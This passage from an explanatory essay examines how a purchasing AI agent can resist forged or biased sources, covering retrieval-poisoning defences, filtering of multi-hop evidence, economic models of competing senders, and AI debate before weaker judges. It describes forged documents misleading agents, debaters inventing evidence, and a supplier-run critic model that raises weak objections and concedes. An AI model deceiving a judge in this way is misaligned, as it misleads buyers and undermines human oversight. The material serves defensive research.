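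These methods can work well within their limits. *PRA-RAG* (2026), another such defence, kept the attack success rate to 1% in one test where a fifth of the passages were malicious, and 68% of answers were correct. But the agent can't use any of these methods to find out whether a supplier is behind a fifth of its search results or most of them.

### When no single source has the answer

Voting also requires that individual sources answer the question. In *DRNoise*, where one false document was often enough to mislead an agent, none of the true records names the right supplier, so the agent has to combine several. A model answering from each true record separately should reply "I don't know" every time, and RobustRAG doesn't count such replies. The false document names a supplier outright, so its answer would receive the only vote.

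*DRNoise* didn't test voting, but GPT-5.4 answered most questions correctly when given all the records and the false document together. Separating the sources keeps a false one from affecting how the model reads the others, but it also prevents the model from combining their information.

Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured the downside of a related method, which scores each passage separately and discards those that don't seem to support an answer. One test question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A passage about the film identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a passage about Temple gives the position. Neither is enough alone, and the question never mentions Temple, so a filter that compares passages with the question is likely to discard the passage about her.

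On three sets of such questions, the filter let through only 35% to 46% of the passages needed. Accuracy fell by 13, 6 and 11 percentage points compared with no filtering at all. Larger models mostly lost more, because they could have used the missing passages. On one set, the filter scored 5 points below the best practical alternative with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, and 19 points below it with a model of 3 billion. (These are all small models, and the unwanted passages were irrelevant, not forged.)

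Breaking the question into steps helps the filter identify passages needed for later steps. Kumar tested how often the filter scored such a passage above one that wasn't needed. With the original question, it did so 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. This rose to 84% with the right sub-question and 64% with sub-questions written by an ordinary language model. Kumar didn't test whether the better scores lead to better final answers.

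Xiang and colleagues suggest applying RobustRAG to each sub-question in turn. The purchasing agent could ask when Brindle Components' certificate expires, then whether each delivery was on time. But each question may have only one or two genuine records that answer it, so one or two forged records could equal them in number. For such narrow questions, who issued a record matters more than how many records agree.

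### Senders who want opposite things

Unlike the honest sources considered so far, a rival supplier has a particular reason to speak up, because it gains if the agent turns the first supplier down. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between interested parties can lead even a naive buyer to the right decision.

The supplier that runs ten genuine tests and shows only its best result gave the agent too little evidence to justify buying. A reliable supplier passes each test 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 20%. If a rival can also see all ten results, the supplier shows every pass, the rival shows every failure, and the agent gets the full record without having to work out what either is hiding. If it buys whenever there are at least six passes, it earns about 0.396 per supplier, almost the full value of perfect information.

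This works because both parties know the facts and can withhold evidence but not forge it. It also needs someone who gains from revealing the evidence that leads to the right decision. Two suppliers that hope to sell the same faulty valve would both keep quiet about the fault.

Even when all the evidence is genuine, adding a source can leave the agent worse informed if showing evidence is expensive. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) explain why in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. A better-informed supplier expects any further information to move the agent's belief, on average, towards the supplier's own. A supplier with good evidence may therefore avoid the expense of showing it and rely on another source to convince the agent.

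Suppose a supplier benefits in proportion to the agent's belief that it is reliable. It has evidence that would put this belief at 80%, and if it stays silent, the belief will be 50%. Showing the evidence costs 0.2 and gains 0.3, so the supplier shows it. Now suppose the agent also has an independent test that is right 80% of the time. If the supplier stays silent, it expects the test to raise the agent's belief to about 61% on average. Showing the evidence would then gain only 0.19, less than the 0.2 cost, so the supplier withholds it.

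The effect reverses if *hiding* evidence costs money, for example because regulators fine companies that do it. Suppose the supplier's evidence would put the agent's belief at 30%, silence would leave it at 50%, and hiding the evidence costs 0.15. Without the test, hiding gains the supplier 0.2, so it stays silent. With the test, the supplier expects the agent's belief to fall to about 43% even if it stays silent, so hiding gains only about 0.13 and the supplier reveals the evidence.

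Kartik and colleagues prove that additional senders always help the receiver in their model when disclosure is free or concealment is costly. When disclosure is costly, an additional sender can hurt the receiver, even if the senders have opposing interests. They also study senders who can falsify their information at a cost, which is closer to forging certificates. Better outside information makes these senders more truthful, because they expect the receiver to learn more of the truth anyway and so gain less from lying.

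If the rival can lie too, competition no longer guarantees the truth. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) analyses two senders who know the same facts, want opposite decisions, and face larger penalties for bigger lies. Some lying occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the receiver still learns everything it needs, but Vaccari rejects these because they rely on implausible beliefs about unexpected reports. In the remaining equilibria, each sender tells the truth only some of the time.

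Suppose a supplier's quality is a number and the agent should buy if it is above zero. A purchase is worth 1 to the supplier, a refusal is worth 1 to its rival, and misstating the quality by *x* costs either of them *x*², so neither will misstate it by more than 1. When the two sides are evenly matched, the agent's best rule is to follow whichever report is further from zero. If the true quality is −3, a lie big enough to change the decision would cost the supplier more than the sale is worth, so both report −3. If the true quality is −0.2, the supplier might claim 0.7. The agent will then buy by mistake if the rival truthfully reports −0.2, but will correctly refuse if the rival exaggerates to −0.9.

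This can happen over a wider range of quality when lying costs less. If lying cost a hundredth as much, each side could afford to misstate quality by up to 10, and even a supplier at −3 might pass itself off as good. An honest supplier would also face forged complaints from its rivals.

Vaccari applies the model to courts. The economist Hyun Song Shin had shown that a judge always does better by hearing two opposed parties than by investigating alone, provided the parties can't falsify evidence. Shin suspected that this might not hold if the parties could falsify evidence, and Vaccari confirms that the judge's own investigation can then be better. By the same reasoning, an agent with limited resources might sometimes do better to run one check of its own than to read what two competitors say about each other.

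### Debate before a weaker judge

AI researchers have proposed creating opposed senders. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument will recognise it once the other side points it out.

The results so far depend on whether the judge is a person or a weaker language model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. In five experiments with 507 people, debate helped the human judges correct themselves. In more than 40 experiments with weaker language models as judges, most settings showed no comparable gain, and in some the judges became less accurate.

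*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about weak judges. It finds that hearing a debate helps them assess a stronger model's answers, as they would to produce rewards for training it. But it also cites 2025 research that compared several ways of supervising a stronger system. Debate succeeded most often for the same gap in ability, though every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. A small purchasing agent judging between two very capable sales models might therefore gain little from hearing them debate.

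Debaters may also argue better for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found this on subjective questions, which have no correct answer. If it also holds for factual questions, debate would favour the side the models already think is true. That helps when the models are right, but a model that has read a forged certificate may believe it.

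In an ordinary written debate, a debater can invent a study or a test result. The opponent can object, but a judge with no way to look it up must decide which model to believe. In some earlier experiments, the debaters argued about a story that the judge couldn't read, and software marked the quotations that really came from it. A debater could still quote selectively or misinterpret a passage, but the judge could spot an invented quotation because it lacked the mark. The purchasing agent could similarly require debaters to cite documents that it can open on the issuer's own site.

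Accurate quotations from a forged document would still pass that test if the document is in the collection that the software checks. The data-processing inequality also limits a debate, as it does a single reasoner, so a debate can't contain more information about a supplier than the two debaters have between them. If both have read only the supplier's pages, and the pages are consistent, neither can expose the forgery, however well they argue. They can add information if one of them searches elsewhere, and a debater who wins by finding a contradiction has a good reason to search.

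The agent also has to choose the debaters itself, because a supplier that can run ten websites can just as easily run its own critic, which raises a few weak objections and then concedes.
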